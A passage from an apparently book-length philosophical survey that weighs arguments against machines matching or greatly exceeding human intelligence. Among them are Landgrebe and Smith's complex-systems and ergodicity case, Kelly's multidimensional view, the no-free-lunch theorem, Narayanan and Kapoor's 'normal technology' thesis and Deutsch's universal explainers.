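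In the 1992 edition of his book, retitled *What Computers Still Can't Do*, Dreyfus thought that a neural network would generalise from examples as people do only if it shared their needs, desires and bodies. He may be right, but a machine that generalises in some other way could still do the work, so this objection is much weaker than the original one.

### Understanding and capability

The philosopher John Searle's Chinese Room, from *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), is probably the most famous argument against thinking machines, but it concerns understanding rather than capability. Searle imagines himself in a room with an English rulebook that tells him which Chinese characters to send out in reply to those that people send in. His replies are as good as a fluent speaker's, though he understands none of them, and he concludes that running a program is not enough for understanding.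 His argument therefore assumes that the room can converse as well as a person, which an opponent of the first premise has to deny. Campero, Shiller and colleagues (2025), in *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?*, draw the distinction more generally. Some objections to conscious machines concern which outputs a machine can produce from which inputs, while others concern its internal organisation or material. Only objections about outputs bear on whether a machine could do a person's intellectual work.

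### The argument from complex systems

The AI entrepreneur Jobst Landgrebe and the philosopher Barry Smith have made the most detailed recent case against the first premise, and their main argument does not depend on souls, on Gödel's theorem or on consciousness. Landgrebe and Smith, in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, first published in 2022, use "AGI" for an AI that is at least as intelligent as people, or that copes with the problems of the human world about as well as they do. They argue roughly as follows:

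1. The only way to engineer an AGI is to emulate in software the human neurocognitive system, meaning the brain and nervous system in so far as they produce thought.
2. To emulate a system, people need a mathematical model that predicts its behaviour.
3. Nobody can build a model of this sort for a complex system.
4. The human neurocognitive system is a complex system.
5. So AGI is impossible.

They claim this rules out even a machine with the general abilities of a crow. In a revised edition of the book, Landgrebe and Smith (2025) keep the same core argument and also apply it to language models such as ChatGPT.

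Landgrebe and Smith use "complex" in a technical sense, contrasting complex systems with "logic systems", whose behaviour explicit equations can capture. Simon (2023), a philosopher who reviewed the first edition, lists the seven features they attribute to complex systems. Such a system gains and loses parts, and its parts interact differently depending on their kind. Several physical forces act on it together. A supply of energy keeps it from settling into equilibrium, and its boundary with its surroundings keeps shifting. Small differences at the start can grow large, and the system is non-ergodic. The weather and the stock market are examples.

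Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, present the lack of ergodicity as the formal core of their argument. Ergodicity is defined for a system with a set of possible states, a measure that assigns probabilities to regions of this set, and a rule T that moves the system from each state to the next without altering those probabilities. A region A is invariant if T<sup>−1</sup>(A) = A, which means that the states T sends into A are exactly the states already in A. The system is ergodic if every invariant region has probability 0 or 1, which means that its states cannot be divided into two regions, each with positive probability, that the system never moves between.

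The mathematician George Birkhoff proved in 1931 what follows from this. For any quantity f with a finite average, and for almost every starting state x,

(1/n) × [f(x) + f(Tx) + … + f(T<sup>n−1</sup>x)] → E[f] as n grows.

The left side is the average of f along a single history of the system, and the right side is the average of f over all possible states. So anyone who watches one history of an ergodic system for long enough will learn its true averages. In a non-ergodic system, the averages they find may depend on where the history began, so one history can be a poor guide to the rest.

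Landgrebe and Smith borrow an example from the physicist Ole Peters. In each round of a gamble, a coin toss multiplies the player's wealth by 1.5 or by 0.6. The average growth factor is (1.5 + 0.6)/2 = 1.05, so the gamble appears to pay 5% a round. But if a player wins as often as she loses, her wealth is multiplied by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9 every two rounds, or by √0.9 ≈ 0.949 per round, a loss of about 5%.

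Two rounds show how both figures can be correct. A player who starts with £100 ends with £225, £90, £90 or £36, each equally likely. The average is £110.25, but three players in four have lost money. After a hundred rounds the average is about £13,000, while the typical player has 52 pence and about 86% of players have lost money. A few enormous winners pull up the average, so it is almost useless for predicting how an individual player will do.

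The gamble illustrates non-ergodicity well, but it is an awkward example for the impossibility argument because a few lines of arithmetic model it completely. Non-ergodicity therefore does not make a system impossible to model. Landgrebe and Smith grant that the example is simple and say that it does not generalise to real complex systems, which lack its recurrent patterns. Their case then depends on whether brains and their surroundings have too few recurrent patterns to be modelled, which the definition of ergodicity cannot settle. They accept that partial models exist, citing language models, which capture mostly correct syntax.

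Landgrebe and Smith apply the idea to machine learning. A training procedure reduces a program's average error on its training examples. That average is a sound estimate of the program's error in later use only if the later cases come from the same probability distribution as the examples. Human behaviour and the human environment keep changing, so they hold that no sample of them is ever adequate, and that excellent results in training guarantee nothing about later performance.

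They are right that there is no guarantee, but a program may still work without one. A doctor who learned from the last decade's patients has no guarantee about the next decade's, but she usually treats them well because most of what she learned about human bodies still applies. How well a learner copes with change depends on how much stays the same, which people have to find out by observation. Non-ergodicity also differs from a change of distribution. Someone with records of many players of Peters's gamble could learn the odds and apply them correctly to the next player, even though every player's wealth is non-ergodic.

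### Universal approximation and the Church–Turing–Deutsch principle

Landgrebe and Smith wrote their 2026 paper partly to answer two theoretical arguments for the first premise. One uses the universal approximation theorems, which George Cybenko and, separately, Kurt Hornik and colleagues proved in 1989. In a common version, a large enough neural network with a single hidden layer can approximate any continuous function to within any chosen margin of error throughout a closed and bounded region. If intelligent behaviour is a function from inputs to outputs, such a network can apparently reproduce it.

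Landgrebe and Smith reply that the theorem establishes only that suitable network settings exist, not that training on finite data will find them. They add that it covers a fixed function on a bounded region, whereas the situations people meet have no fixed bounds, and that it assumes there is a stable function to approximate. These are fair points. For every curable disease, some sequence of English sentences describes a cure, but knowing this doesn't help anyone write it. Defenders of the first premise should not rely on universal approximation, and the existence-proof argument doesn't need it.

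The other argument starts from physics. The Church–Turing thesis, which Alonzo Church and Turing put forward in 1936, holds that a Turing machine (a simple idealised computer) can calculate anything that a person could calculate by following a mechanical procedure. In 1985 the physicist David Deutsch proposed a stronger claim about nature, now known as the Church–Turing–Deutsch principle, which says that a universal computing machine can perfectly simulate every finite physical system. Quantum effects prevent classical Turing machines from satisfying the principle as Deutsch meant it, so he described a universal quantum computer that could. If the brain is a finite physical system, such a computer could simulate it, and a machine could therefore do whatever the brain can do.

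Landgrebe and Smith give three replies. First, they note that the principle is a conjecture and say that modern physics does not support it, since physicists have good models mainly of artificial or highly idealised situations. Second, they argue that a simulation needs the equations for the particular system and its exact starting state. For a brain, that would mean specifying the quantum state of roughly 10<sup>26</sup> interacting particles and the surroundings they exchange energy with, which nobody can measure. Third, they argue that even an exact simulation of one brain would reproduce only one history of a non-ergodic system and would not predict an open environment.

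The last reply fails because a machine that exactly reproduced one engineer's brain, connected to suitable senses, would do engineering as well as she does, which is all the first premise requires. Her own brain does not contain a predictive model of everything she may meet either. The reply about measurement is correct, but it applies only to a simulation of every particle. The approximate emulation Chalmers has in mind does not need that much precision.

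Landgrebe and Smith are strict materialists, and in these replies they say they have never suggested that intelligence involves anything non-physical. They claim that people will never obtain the equations and starting state needed to calculate a complex system's behaviour, not that computers couldn't do the calculation if people had them. This is closer to doubting the third premise, that people could build the machine, than to doubting what machines can do.

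### Whether a builder has to model the brain

The first step of their argument is that people could create an AGI only by emulating the brain. Rapaport, a computer scientist at Smith's university, denies this in his review *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* (2024). He distinguishes simulating a system, which means producing the same outputs from the same inputs by any method, from emulating it, which also requires going through the same internal steps. For example, two programs can sort a list by different methods and return the same result. He thinks most AI researchers aim only at simulation. A machine also doesn't have to match a particular person, because human abilities cover a range and it need only fall within it. He compares Landgrebe and Smith to someone who thinks a ladder is the only way to reach the moon and points out that no ladder is long enough.

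Landgrebe and Smith answer that intelligent behaviour depends on the whole system working, since a neurological disease or a drug that disturbs only part of the brain is enough to impair people. This is good evidence that brains need their parts, but it is not evidence that everything intelligent needs the same parts, just as the fact that birds fly badly with damaged feathers is not evidence that aeroplanes need feathers.

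Simon argues that how accurate an emulation must be depends on its purpose. Nobody can predict to the minute when a particular hurricane will reach land, but meteorologists can build models that behave as hurricanes generally do. Copying one person's mind might require the precision of a to-the-minute forecast, but creating a new intelligent system requires at most a model of how minds generally behave. The new system would only have to be as intelligent as people, and may not need to be as complex. If complexity did prove essential, Simon thinks machines could have it. He points out that a network's values change throughout its training, that training can get stuck in one region of the possible settings, and that tiny differences can lead to quite different results.

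The second step, that builders need a model that predicts the behaviour of what they build, is also doubtful. Rapaport observes that people build steam engines and computers, even though Landgrebe and Smith themselves say that nobody can fully analyse these mathematically. Developers of language models can't predict in detail what a trained network will do, and evolution produced brains without any such model.

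Landgrebe and Smith would answer that a trained network is itself a model, and a limited one. They predict that machines will not cope with text sequences absent from their training material. Taken literally, this is false, because most prompts longer than a few words are new, and chatbots often answer them sensibly. The prediction must therefore be about new *kinds* of situation, and whether machines can cope with those is an empirical question. Landgrebe and Smith argue that benchmark scores overstate what present systems can do, but they also say that flawed benchmarks cannot show AGI to be impossible.

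The argument may still show that brain emulation cannot work. In the earlier example of three independent methods, removing emulation lowers the chance that at least one works from 78% to 64%, and the chance that people will ever build a superintelligence from about 35% to about 29%.

### How people cope with an unpredictable world

Landgrebe and Smith also argue that an AGI would fail because it would have to act in a world full of complex systems that nobody can model adequately. But people live in the same world and have no adequate models of it either.

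Simon finds an equivocation in the word "cope". People deal with hurricanes and stock market crashes using rough approximations rather than perfect predictions, and some of the best approximations for hurricanes are computer models. If using rough approximations counts as coping, a machine could cope that way too. If it doesn't, people don't cope, and a machine need not cope to equal them.

Rapaport goes further and argues that thinking *has* to rely on incomplete models, because a creature that attended to every detail of its surroundings would never act. For self-driving cars, Landgrebe and Smith ask for the kind of reliability that a mathematical proof provides. Rapaport replies that human drivers don't have it, and that what matters is whether the cars have fewer serious accidents than people do.

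Rapaport's criticism partly fails because he takes Landgrebe and Smith to require a perfect model of the brain. According to Simon, they call a model "adequate" if it is accurate enough for the task. They can therefore agree that perfection is unnecessary and still maintain that the required accuracy is unattainable. But they then need to say how much accuracy ordinary intellectual work requires and show that no artificial system could attain it. The unpredictability of the world doesn't show this, since people do the work with whatever accuracy they have.

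In their 2026 paper, Landgrebe and Smith say that brains differ from machines in that a human brain can respond suitably to a new situation without any preparation, which is what they mean by intelligence. They also describe a practical intelligence that operates below consciousness, and say that nobody could ever supply training data for it. This recalls Dreyfus and is plausible for a machine that learns only from text. But a robot with cameras and touch sensors could gather its own data, so saying that such data could never be supplied requires a separate argument.

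Materialists need to explain how the brain copes with situations unlike those it learned from. The brain grew from a finite set of genes and learned from a finite past, and it has no more guarantee than a computer does that the future will resemble that past. If materialism is true, whatever lets the brain succeed anyway is a physical mechanism. Landgrebe and Smith may be right that nobody understands this mechanism, but then the question is again whether builders have to understand it.

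### From "unobtainable" to "impossible"

Landgrebe and Smith distinguish three kinds of impossibility. Something is technically impossible if present technology cannot achieve it, physically impossible if it would break a law of physics, and mathematically impossible if mathematics alone rules it out. They say they mainly mean the third kind. Their example is the halting problem, the task of writing a program that can tell whether any given program will eventually stop.

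Turing showed in 1936 that no program can solve the halting problem, which is to determine whether any given program will eventually stop or run forever. His proof shows what a claim of mathematical impossibility requires. Suppose someone had written a program that solves the problem. A programmer could then write a second program that runs the first one on the second program's code and does the opposite of the result. The second program would run forever if the result was "stops", and stop if the result was "runs forever". The first program would be wrong either way, so it cannot exist, however clever programmers become.

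Rapaport objects that Landgrebe and Smith have no proof of this kind. He argues that they conflate the claim that nobody currently knows a mathematical method for modelling complex systems with the claim that there cannot be one, and that their evidence supports only the first. They write that *existing* forms of mathematics cannot model the nervous system, and they accept that mathematicians will discover new types of model. But they rule out a sufficient advance because it would have to be more far-reaching than the invention of calculus, and because the physicists Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg thought it would never come. Rapaport replies that hunter-gatherers couldn't have imagined calculus either, and that two great physicists can be wrong about the future of mathematics.

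They also compare AGI to a perpetual motion machine. But a perpetual motion machine would break a law of physics, and by their own account a thinking machine would not, because brains obey physics and still think. The textbook on complex systems that they rely on, by Stefan Thurner and colleagues, rejects the idea that such systems are incomprehensible and calls them "algorithmic". Rapaport treats this as significant, though Thurner and colleagues may only mean that complex systems develop step by step, not that anyone could write the program.

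The 2026 paper widens the gap between the claim and its support. Its opening says that AGI is "mathematically impossible", but in the discussion Landgrebe and Smith write that simulation in principle is compatible with the "in-practice unobtainability" of the models. They do not think that the human mind can create mathematics that captures complex systems as wholes, and they are "confident" that no learning system will stay reliable as its environment keeps changing. These are forecasts. They may turn out to be correct, but a forecast about future mathematicians is much weaker than a theorem. (Other critics have offered an actual theorem, which concerns the computing resources that such a machine would need.)

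### Whether these arguments exalt the mind or doubt the engineers

Believers who hold that only a soul can think have a high opinion of the human mind, but their view implies nothing about the skill of engineers, since even the most skilled engineer might be unable to give a machine a soul. Lucas also gives the mind a special place. He argues that a mathematician can always find a truth that a given machine misses, but he has to assume that she is consistent, which real mathematicians are not. Penrose shares this high opinion of mathematical insight but thinks it comes from physics, so he has no reason to think that engineers could never make use of it.

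Dreyfus admired humbler skills, such as walking across a crowded room and knowing how close to stand to a stranger. He thought that researchers had failed because they mistook these skills for reasoning. He objected to their theory of the mind, and later engineers succeeded at many of the tasks he discussed by giving up that theory. Searle did not doubt the engineers' skill or the machine's performance.

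Landgrebe and Smith apply their argument to more than the human mind. They consider crows as far beyond engineering as people are, and they think turbulent water resists mathematics in the same way. They also call themselves "fervent optimists" about the kinds of AI they think are achievable, and Landgrebe founded a company that sells such systems. But they doubt that people could ever find the mathematics. Rapaport concludes that "all they offer is pessimism", which is a little harsh. They have evidence, including physicists' failure to find a general theory of turbulence despite the hopes that Andrei Kolmogorov's papers raised in 1941. However, that evidence only covers what mathematicians have managed so far, so of all these denials theirs comes closest to what Russell calls betting against human ingenuity.

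## The view that nothing could be much more intelligent than people

Someone can accept that a machine could do whatever a human mind does and still doubt that anything could do it much better. Such a person doubts the second premise, that the human level is not the highest possible. The best-known versions of this view rest mainly on ideas about what intelligence is, and most people who hold them expect a great deal from machines, people, or both.

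### Whether intelligence is a single scale

In *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* (2017), an essay on his blog The Technium, *Wired*'s founding editor Kevin Kelly argues that "smarter than humans" is a meaningless concept. He objects to drawings of intelligence as a line, with small animals at one end, geniuses further along, and machines about to overtake them. He thinks minds are different mixtures of many abilities, including deduction, spatial reasoning, emotional intelligence and several kinds of memory. Nobody can put a parrot, a dolphin, an octopus and a gorilla in order of intelligence. A squirrel can remember where it left several thousand acorns, which is far beyond any person, though it is unintelligent in other ways.

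Kelly is right that one number can't describe a mind, but one mind can still be smarter than another. Suppose each mind has a score for each ability, and one mind *dominates* another if it scores at least as high on every ability and higher on at least one. With two abilities, if one mind scores (9, 3) and another scores (4, 8), neither dominates the other, but a mind that scores (9, 8) dominates both. Some pairs of minds therefore can't be ranked, but that doesn't settle whether a machine and a human would be such a pair.

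Russell argues that a machine could exceed people on every dimension of intelligence that matters, but that it wouldn't need to in order to be smarter than them. Chimpanzees probably have better short-term memory than people, even for sequences of digits. If one such advantage were enough to prevent a ranking, it would be meaningless to call people smarter than chimpanzees. Chimpanzees would still survive only because people allow it.

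The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, makes a similar reply in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, borrowing a parody by Ben Garfinkel and colleagues that "proves" no machine could ever be larger than a human. Size, like intelligence, has many dimensions. A snake forty feet long and six inches wide is longer than a person but much thinner, and a hot-air balloon seems to have negative weight. Yet a jumbo jet is larger than a person. Similarly, nobody can settle whether Mozart was smarter than Einstein, but Mozart was certainly smarter than a tree shrew. The parody refutes the charge that such comparisons are meaningless, but it can't show that a machine will ever surpass people as Mozart surpassed the shrew, which is what someone who denies the second premise disputes.

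A machine's chance of counting as superintelligent depends heavily on how many kinds of intellectual work it has to excel at. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there are 20 kinds, and that a machine has a 95% chance of greatly exceeding the best humans at each, independently of the others. The chance that it does so at all 20 is only 36%, but the chance that it does so at 18 or more is 92%. Kelly's standard is close to requiring all 20, while the usual definitions of superintelligence require something like 18 or more.

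The abilities may not be independent either. In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman reported that schoolchildren who did well in one subject tended to do well in others, and later researchers have found the same pattern across many mental tests. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that intelligence can have many dimensions that are still correlated. They need not be correlated in machines as they are in people, since a calculator is superb at arithmetic and can do nothing else.

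### Trade-offs and finite limits

Kelly's better argument comes from engineering. He says that designers can never optimise everything at once, so a mind that does everything will be like a Swiss Army knife, passable at many jobs and excellent at none. He expects artificial minds to exceed people in many dimensions, but predicts that "no one entity will do all we do better". He notes that after two centuries of industry, machines as a class can outrun, outlift and outcut any person, yet no single machine beats an average person at everything physical.

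The comparison with physical machines is weaker than it looks. A crane can't sprint because the same steel can't be both a heavy arm and a light leg, but storing a translation program doesn't make a computer worse at chess. Trade-offs also apply to a fixed amount of resources, and a machine doesn't have to be limited to what a brain has. In any case, a superintelligence can be a system of machines. A large hospital treats more kinds of illness well than any one doctor could, because it employs specialists and sends each patient to the right one. Kelly's prediction about a single entity doesn't rule out this arrangement.

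Kelly also lists kinds of mind that people might build or meet. The first, which he calls the easiest to imagine, is a mind like a human's that answers faster. Such a mind is already a form of superintelligence if it is fast enough. Another is a mind that can create a greater mind, which can in turn create a still greater one. Kelly accepts that minds can be compared, at least sometimes, when he calls one "greater" than another.

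Kelly's other argument for a ceiling, meaning a best performance that no system could improve on, is that nothing physical is infinite. He says that temperature, speed and space all have limits, so intelligence presumably does too, and asks what evidence there is that humans aren't already at that limit. Russell thinks the argument from infinity hardly merits refutation. A finite limit can still be far above human ability. Nothing travels faster than light, for example, but light is about thirty million times as fast as a sprinter. Kelly's question is stronger than his argument, because no known example proves the second premise. But he also says that calculators and search engines already exceed people in some dimensions, and he gives no reason to think that people are at the maximum in the others.

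Two of Kelly's points could be right even if superintelligence is possible. He argues that computers can imitate any thinking only if time and memory are unlimited, and that in real time human-like thought probably needs human-like tissue. This would make it hard to copy a person in silicon, but a machine could still do a person's work by thinking differently, and Kelly himself considers this difference AI's chief advantage. He also criticises "thinkism", the belief that intelligence alone would cure cancer or stop ageing, when researchers would still need years of experiments. If he is right, a superintelligence could still exist, but it would achieve less, and more slowly, than its admirers hope. Kelly still expects engineers to create a great many new kinds of mind.

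### Specialists and the no-free-lunch theorem

Goldfeder and colleagues defend a more technical version of the view that minds must specialise. They argue that people seem general to themselves because they can't perceive their own blind spots. For example, they say that Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the best chess player in history, is good at chess for a human but not objectively, because programmers can easily write software that plays far better. Evolution equipped people to survive in the physical world, where chess didn't matter.

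To show that no system could be good at everything, they use a theorem that David Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997, known as "no free lunch". It concerns algorithms that search through a finite set of options, testing one at a time without repeats and using the results so far to choose the next. Let *f* be an assignment of a value to every option, *m* the number of tests, and *d* the sequence of values that the algorithm finds. For any two algorithms *a*<sub>1</sub> and *a*<sub>2</sub>,

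Σ<sub>f</sub> P(*d* | *f*, *m*, *a*<sub>1</sub>) = Σ<sub>f</sub> P(*d* | *f*, *m*, *a*<sub>2</sub>),

where the sums run over every possible assignment. So if all assignments are equally likely, no algorithm does better than any other.

An example with three boxes shows why. Each box either holds a coin or is empty, so there are eight possible arrangements, and a searcher may open two boxes. One searcher always opens the first and second. Another opens the first, then opens the second if she found a coin and the third if she didn't. Each finds at least one coin in exactly six of the eight arrangements. The second searcher's cleverer strategy doesn't help her because, across all eight arrangements, knowing what is in one box tells her nothing about the others.

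Goldfeder and colleagues conclude that an intelligence good at every computable task is infeasible. They also argue that if a system divides a finite amount of energy among infinitely many tasks, almost nothing is left for each.

Both arguments rule out a machine that does literally everything, but superintelligence requires much less than that. The theorem averages over every conceivable problem, and nearly all of these have no pattern to find. For example, if each case has twenty yes-or-no features, there are about a million possible cases, and the number of ways to sort them into two groups has more than 315,000 digits. In almost all of these ways, knowing where a million cases belong would not help with the next. Intellectual work deals with the tiny minority of problems that have patterns.

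The theorem also applies to brains, so an engineer does no better than a flatworm when averaged over all possible problems. But engineers are much better at designing bridges. The theorem is therefore compatible with enormous differences in ability on the problems people care about, and it gives no reason to think that nothing could be much better at them than people are.

The practical evidence for specialisation is harder to dismiss. A network that learns several tasks may do worse at some of them, because the tasks compete for its capacity. Goldfeder and colleagues cite AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, as an example of what designers can achieve by concentrating on one problem. They doubt that a machine that also folded laundry would predict those shapes as well. They allow an exception for a machine that looks like a generalist from the outside but specialises internally,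 for instance by sending each query to the part of the network best suited to it.

Their argument about resources also compares machines with other machines. A specialized machine probably outperforms a general one with the same resources. But a general machine with a thousand times a human expert's resources could divide them among a hundred fields and still have ten times the expert's resources in each. The theorem doesn't establish whether the extra resources would improve performance by a comparable amount.

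Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, objected in December 2025 to the claim that people aren't general, and Elon Musk agreed with him. As Goldfeder and colleagues report his objection, those who make this claim confuse general intelligence with universal intelligence. Universal intelligence means acting intelligently in every computable environment, which nobody claims people can do. Hassabis calls the brain general because, like a Turing machine, it could learn anything computable if it had enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that people's time, memory and attention are too limited for them to handle more than a tiny fraction of the possible problems.

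One side is largely describing a brain with unlimited resources, and the other a brain with the resources it has. Neither description implies that people are near the upper limit of intelligence. If Hassabis is right, a machine as general as a brain, but with far more memory and time, could learn things that people in practice can't. If Goldfeder and colleagues are right, even the best humans may be mediocre by any objective standard, as they say Carlsen is at chess, and that is a reason to accept the second premise.

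Goldfeder and colleagues come close to accepting that superintelligence is possible, since they propose replacing AGI as a goal with machines that learn to outdo people. They call this goal Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence, and would measure it by how quickly a system acquires new skills. One such system might not be a superintelligence, but copies of it trained in different fields could together amount to one. They also insist that a goal for the field must be feasible, and reject several definitions of AGI as infeasible, so they could hardly propose superhuman machines if they thought nobody could build them.

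### People with AI as the comparison

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor call superintelligent AI "incoherent as usually conceptualized". Like Kelly, they deny that intelligence lies on a one-dimensional scale, but they rely more on another argument. They say that AI's effects depend on power, the ability to change one's environment, and that people have become more powerful through technology. They see AI as one more technology for people to use. They therefore argue that AI should be compared with people who have AI to help them, and they see no useful sense of "intelligence" in which AI would surpass those people.

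This view has some merit. A pocket calculator can beat an unaided accountant at long division, but people don't conclude that calculators have surpassed accountants, because accountants can use calculators.

*AI is Not Normal Technology* replies that the claim is approximately true by definition. People with a machine to help them can always accept its answer, so if they judge sensibly when to defer, they will do at least as well as the machine alone. This would be true even of a machine as far above people as people are above mice, so it can't be evidence that such a machine is impossible.

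In chess, a person working with a computer may contribute little. After losing to IBM's Deep Blue computer in 1997, world champion Garry Kasparov promoted "centaur" chess, played by teams of a human and a computer. He maintained until at least 2017 that such teams beat the strongest computer playing alone. According to the post, the human partner had become useless by about 2013. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that the human on a chess team can hardly do better than defer to the computer. But by their comparison, the computer has not overtaken people with computers and never will.

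Comparing a machine with people becomes informative if the people may use every tool except the machine being tested. A machine that greatly outperformed teams of experts using the best other software would be superintelligent in a sense that matters. This test is harder than beating unaided individuals, and Narayanan and Kapoor are right to want it.

Their emphasis on power suits their subject, which is how AI will affect society and how governments should respond. The post objects that intelligence has generally helped people gain power, and that the most powerful people hire physicists. That may be true, but the second premise is about capability, and a machine could outthink everyone without having influence over anything. Someone who thinks power is the important question is addressing a different issue, perhaps for good reasons, and has not denied that superintelligence could exist.

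### Tasks with a low ceiling

Narayanan and Kapoor also make an argument that does bear directly on the second premise. In slides that share the title of their essay, *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan divides the limits on human ability into three kinds: computational, as in chess; intrinsic, as in writing; and limits of knowledge, as in medical research. Machines beat people at chess because people can't calculate fast enough, but he argues that most tasks aren't like chess. In the essay, he and Kapoor say that many areas have a high "irreducible error", which comes from chance in the events themselves, and that people are already close to the limit it sets.

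Forecasting makes the idea precise. Score a forecast by the square of the gap between the probability that the forecaster gave and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A lower score is better. If the available evidence makes the true chance *p* and the forecaster says *q*, the expected score is

*p*(1 − *p*) + (*p* − *q*)².

Part of a forecaster's expected error comes from the uncertainty of the event itself, and only the rest depends on skill. If an event has a 70% chance of happening, a perfect forecaster who says 70% has an expected Brier score of 0.21, where lower is better. Someone who says 60% has an expected score of 0.22. Greater intelligence could improve her expected score by at most 0.01, which is less than 5% of it.

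On this basis, Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will not be able to meaningfully outperform trained humans at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly when the humans work in teams, and especially when those teams have simple automated tools. They also predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans at persuading people to act against their own self-interest.

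These predictions are narrower than they may sound. A machine would not refute the first by forecasting better than the general public, or the second by winning debates on subjects where the audience has little at stake. The predictions can be tested, which makes this the most useful conceptual challenge to the second premise.

However, "irreducible" only means irreducible given certain evidence. Suppose the events to which current evidence gives a 70% chance are of two equally common kinds, one with a 95% chance and the other with a 45% chance. A forecaster with evidence that tells them apart would expect a score of about 0.15, well below the supposed minimum of 0.21. A machine that read every local newspaper in a country might find such evidence. It might also find none, because some events are probably close to random given any evidence that anyone could collect in time.

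Even if both predictions hold, they cover only two tasks. To refute the second premise, Narayanan and Kapoor would have to show that people are near the ceiling in most intellectual work, including mathematics, engineering and programming, where chance plays a much smaller part than it does in elections. Medical research is an awkward case for them. New experiments reduce a shortage of knowledge, so the shortage isn't a fixed ceiling, and some researchers are better than others at choosing which experiments to run. Their view is a claim about how unpredictable the world is. It isn't pessimistic about people, since they think trained forecasters do nearly as well as anything could.

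### Universal explainers

David Deutsch, whose principle about simulating physical systems came up in the case for machine minds, argues in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) that people are "universal explainers", able to understand anything that can be understood. If so, no machine could have thoughts beyond us in the way quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee.

*David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI*, a LessWrong post, quotes the core of the argument. The astrophysicist Martin Rees had speculated that some aspects of reality might exceed the capacity of human brains. Deutsch replies that if "capacity" means speed and memory, people can already extend both with computers, as they did for centuries with pencil and paper. If it means some further ability that no amount of computing could supply, he answers that brains, like computers, are already universal in what they can compute.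 He thinks that anyone who supposes part of the world is still closed to them is supposing that it has no explanation, which is close to believing in the supernatural.

The idea of universality comes from computing, but Deutsch also finds it in writing. A script with one picture for each word can record only the words that have pictures, and each new picture adds only one word. An alphabet can record every word in the language, including words nobody has invented yet, and no later script could record more. He thinks human thought crossed a similar threshold and that there is no higher one. In *Beyond Reward and Punishment* (2019), Deutsch says that for most of our species' history our ancestors were barely people, but not because of any inadequacy in their brains.

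One objection is that a person can carry out every step of a computation without understanding it. A commenter on the LessWrong post says he could have learned the rules of Boolean logic in kindergarten, and so could have performed any computational operation, but without knowing why he was doing it or how it related to anything else. Similarly, adults might be able to write down and check every part of a theory with ten thousand parts that make sense only together, and still never grasp the whole. Pencil and paper extend what a person can store far more than what she can keep in mind at once.

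Deutsch can answer that people have dealt with this problem before by finding better concepts. Multiplication is much easier in modern numerals than in Roman ones, and students now learn in a term what took Newton years. This is a good answer for the theories that people have managed to simplify. But it is a conjecture that they could simplify every true theory, and the universality of computers doesn't prove it, because that universality assumes unlimited memory and time.

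Other critics think Deutsch is too hopeful. Scientific American's *Is David Deutsch's Vision of Endless Understanding Delusional?* calls it delusional to hope, as he does, that science will keep making the world more comprehensible. This pessimism about human understanding helps the case for superintelligence. If some truths are beyond people for reasons peculiar to human brains, a different kind of mind might be able to reach them.

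### Whether speed and memory would be enough

Deutsch rules out a quality superintelligence whose ideas no person could ever follow, but he allows machines that think faster and remember more than people. Even if he is right, such machines may be enough to meet the definition of superintelligence.

Andrew Wiles worked for about seven years on his proof of Fermat's Last Theorem before he announced it. A mind with his abilities, running ten thousand times faster, would do that much thinking in about six hours. Mathematicians could follow its proofs, as they followed Wiles's, but they couldn't compete with a machine that produced several a day. Better memory would also lead to discoveries. In 1986 the information scientist Don Swanson connected two sets of medical papers that didn't cite each other and inferred that fish oil might relieve Raynaud's syndrome, a circulation disorder. A small clinical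 trial later supported him. A machine that remembered every paper could look for such connections across the whole literature.

Deutsch's point about pencils suggests the reply that people could gain the same speed and memory by using computers. But a tool speeds up only the part of the work that a person can hand over to it. If thinking that she has to do herself takes up a fifth of a project's time, even an infinitely fast computer can only make the project five times as fast. A machine that did all the thinking at ten thousand times her speed would not have this limit, although she and the machine might both have to wait for experiments.

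Speed helps a mind much less if that mind isn't universal. The writer Vernor Vinge asked in 1993 whether a thousand years of a dog's life, run at high speed, would produce any human insight. It probably wouldn't. But if people are universal explainers, a thousand years of human thought can lead to anything that is understandable, so someone who thinks more highly of the human mind should expect a faster copy of it to be more capable.

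Speed and memory alone would therefore be enough to meet the standard "greatly exceeds the best humans in nearly all kinds of intellectual work", since nearly all of that work is limited by deadlines or by how much one person can know. They would not be enough for Chalmers's stricter comparison with a mouse, if that requires a difference in kind. They would also not be enough where taste matters more than time, as in poetry, since a poet who could write a thousand drafts in a minute would still have to recognise the best one.

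Deutsch's reasons for denying the stricter version also support the third premise, that people could build such a machine. He holds that people can achieve anything the laws of nature don't forbid if they have the right knowledge, and that they can create that knowledge. He also thinks that an artificial intelligence would be a universal explainer, no different in kind from a person. His denial is the least pessimistic of these, and it allows that engineers could build a mind like ours and run it ten thousand times as fast.

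## Evidence on how far machines can exceed human performance

For some tasks, researchers have measured how much room there is for performance above that of the best people. Arguments about what intelligence is can't settle this question. The results differ a great deal between tasks, and they bear directly on the second premise, that the human level is not the highest possible.

### Tasks with and without a low ceiling

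Noughts and crosses has only 5,478 possible positions, and a child can learn to play it perfectly in an afternoon. A superintelligence would draw every game against a child who has learned this. AI Impacts lists everyday tasks from which people already get most of the possible value, such as choosing lunch from a menu, making a booking and writing down a phone number. If someone's usual choice gives her 90% of the enjoyment of the best dish, a perfect choice would increase her enjoyment by only a ninth. AI Impacts adds that a machine might still do such tasks much faster or more cheaply. A firm that takes a million bookings a year would benefit from that, even though the bookings themselves would be no better.

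Chaotic systems limit prediction in a different way, because small errors in measuring the starting state grow exponentially. If the error in a forecast doubles every day, a forecaster who measures the starting state a thousand times more precisely gains only about ten days, since ten doublings multiply an error by 1,024. Another ten days would take another thousandfold improvement. According to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, weather forecasts become random about 15 days ahead, and a more intelligent forecaster could do little to extend that limit.

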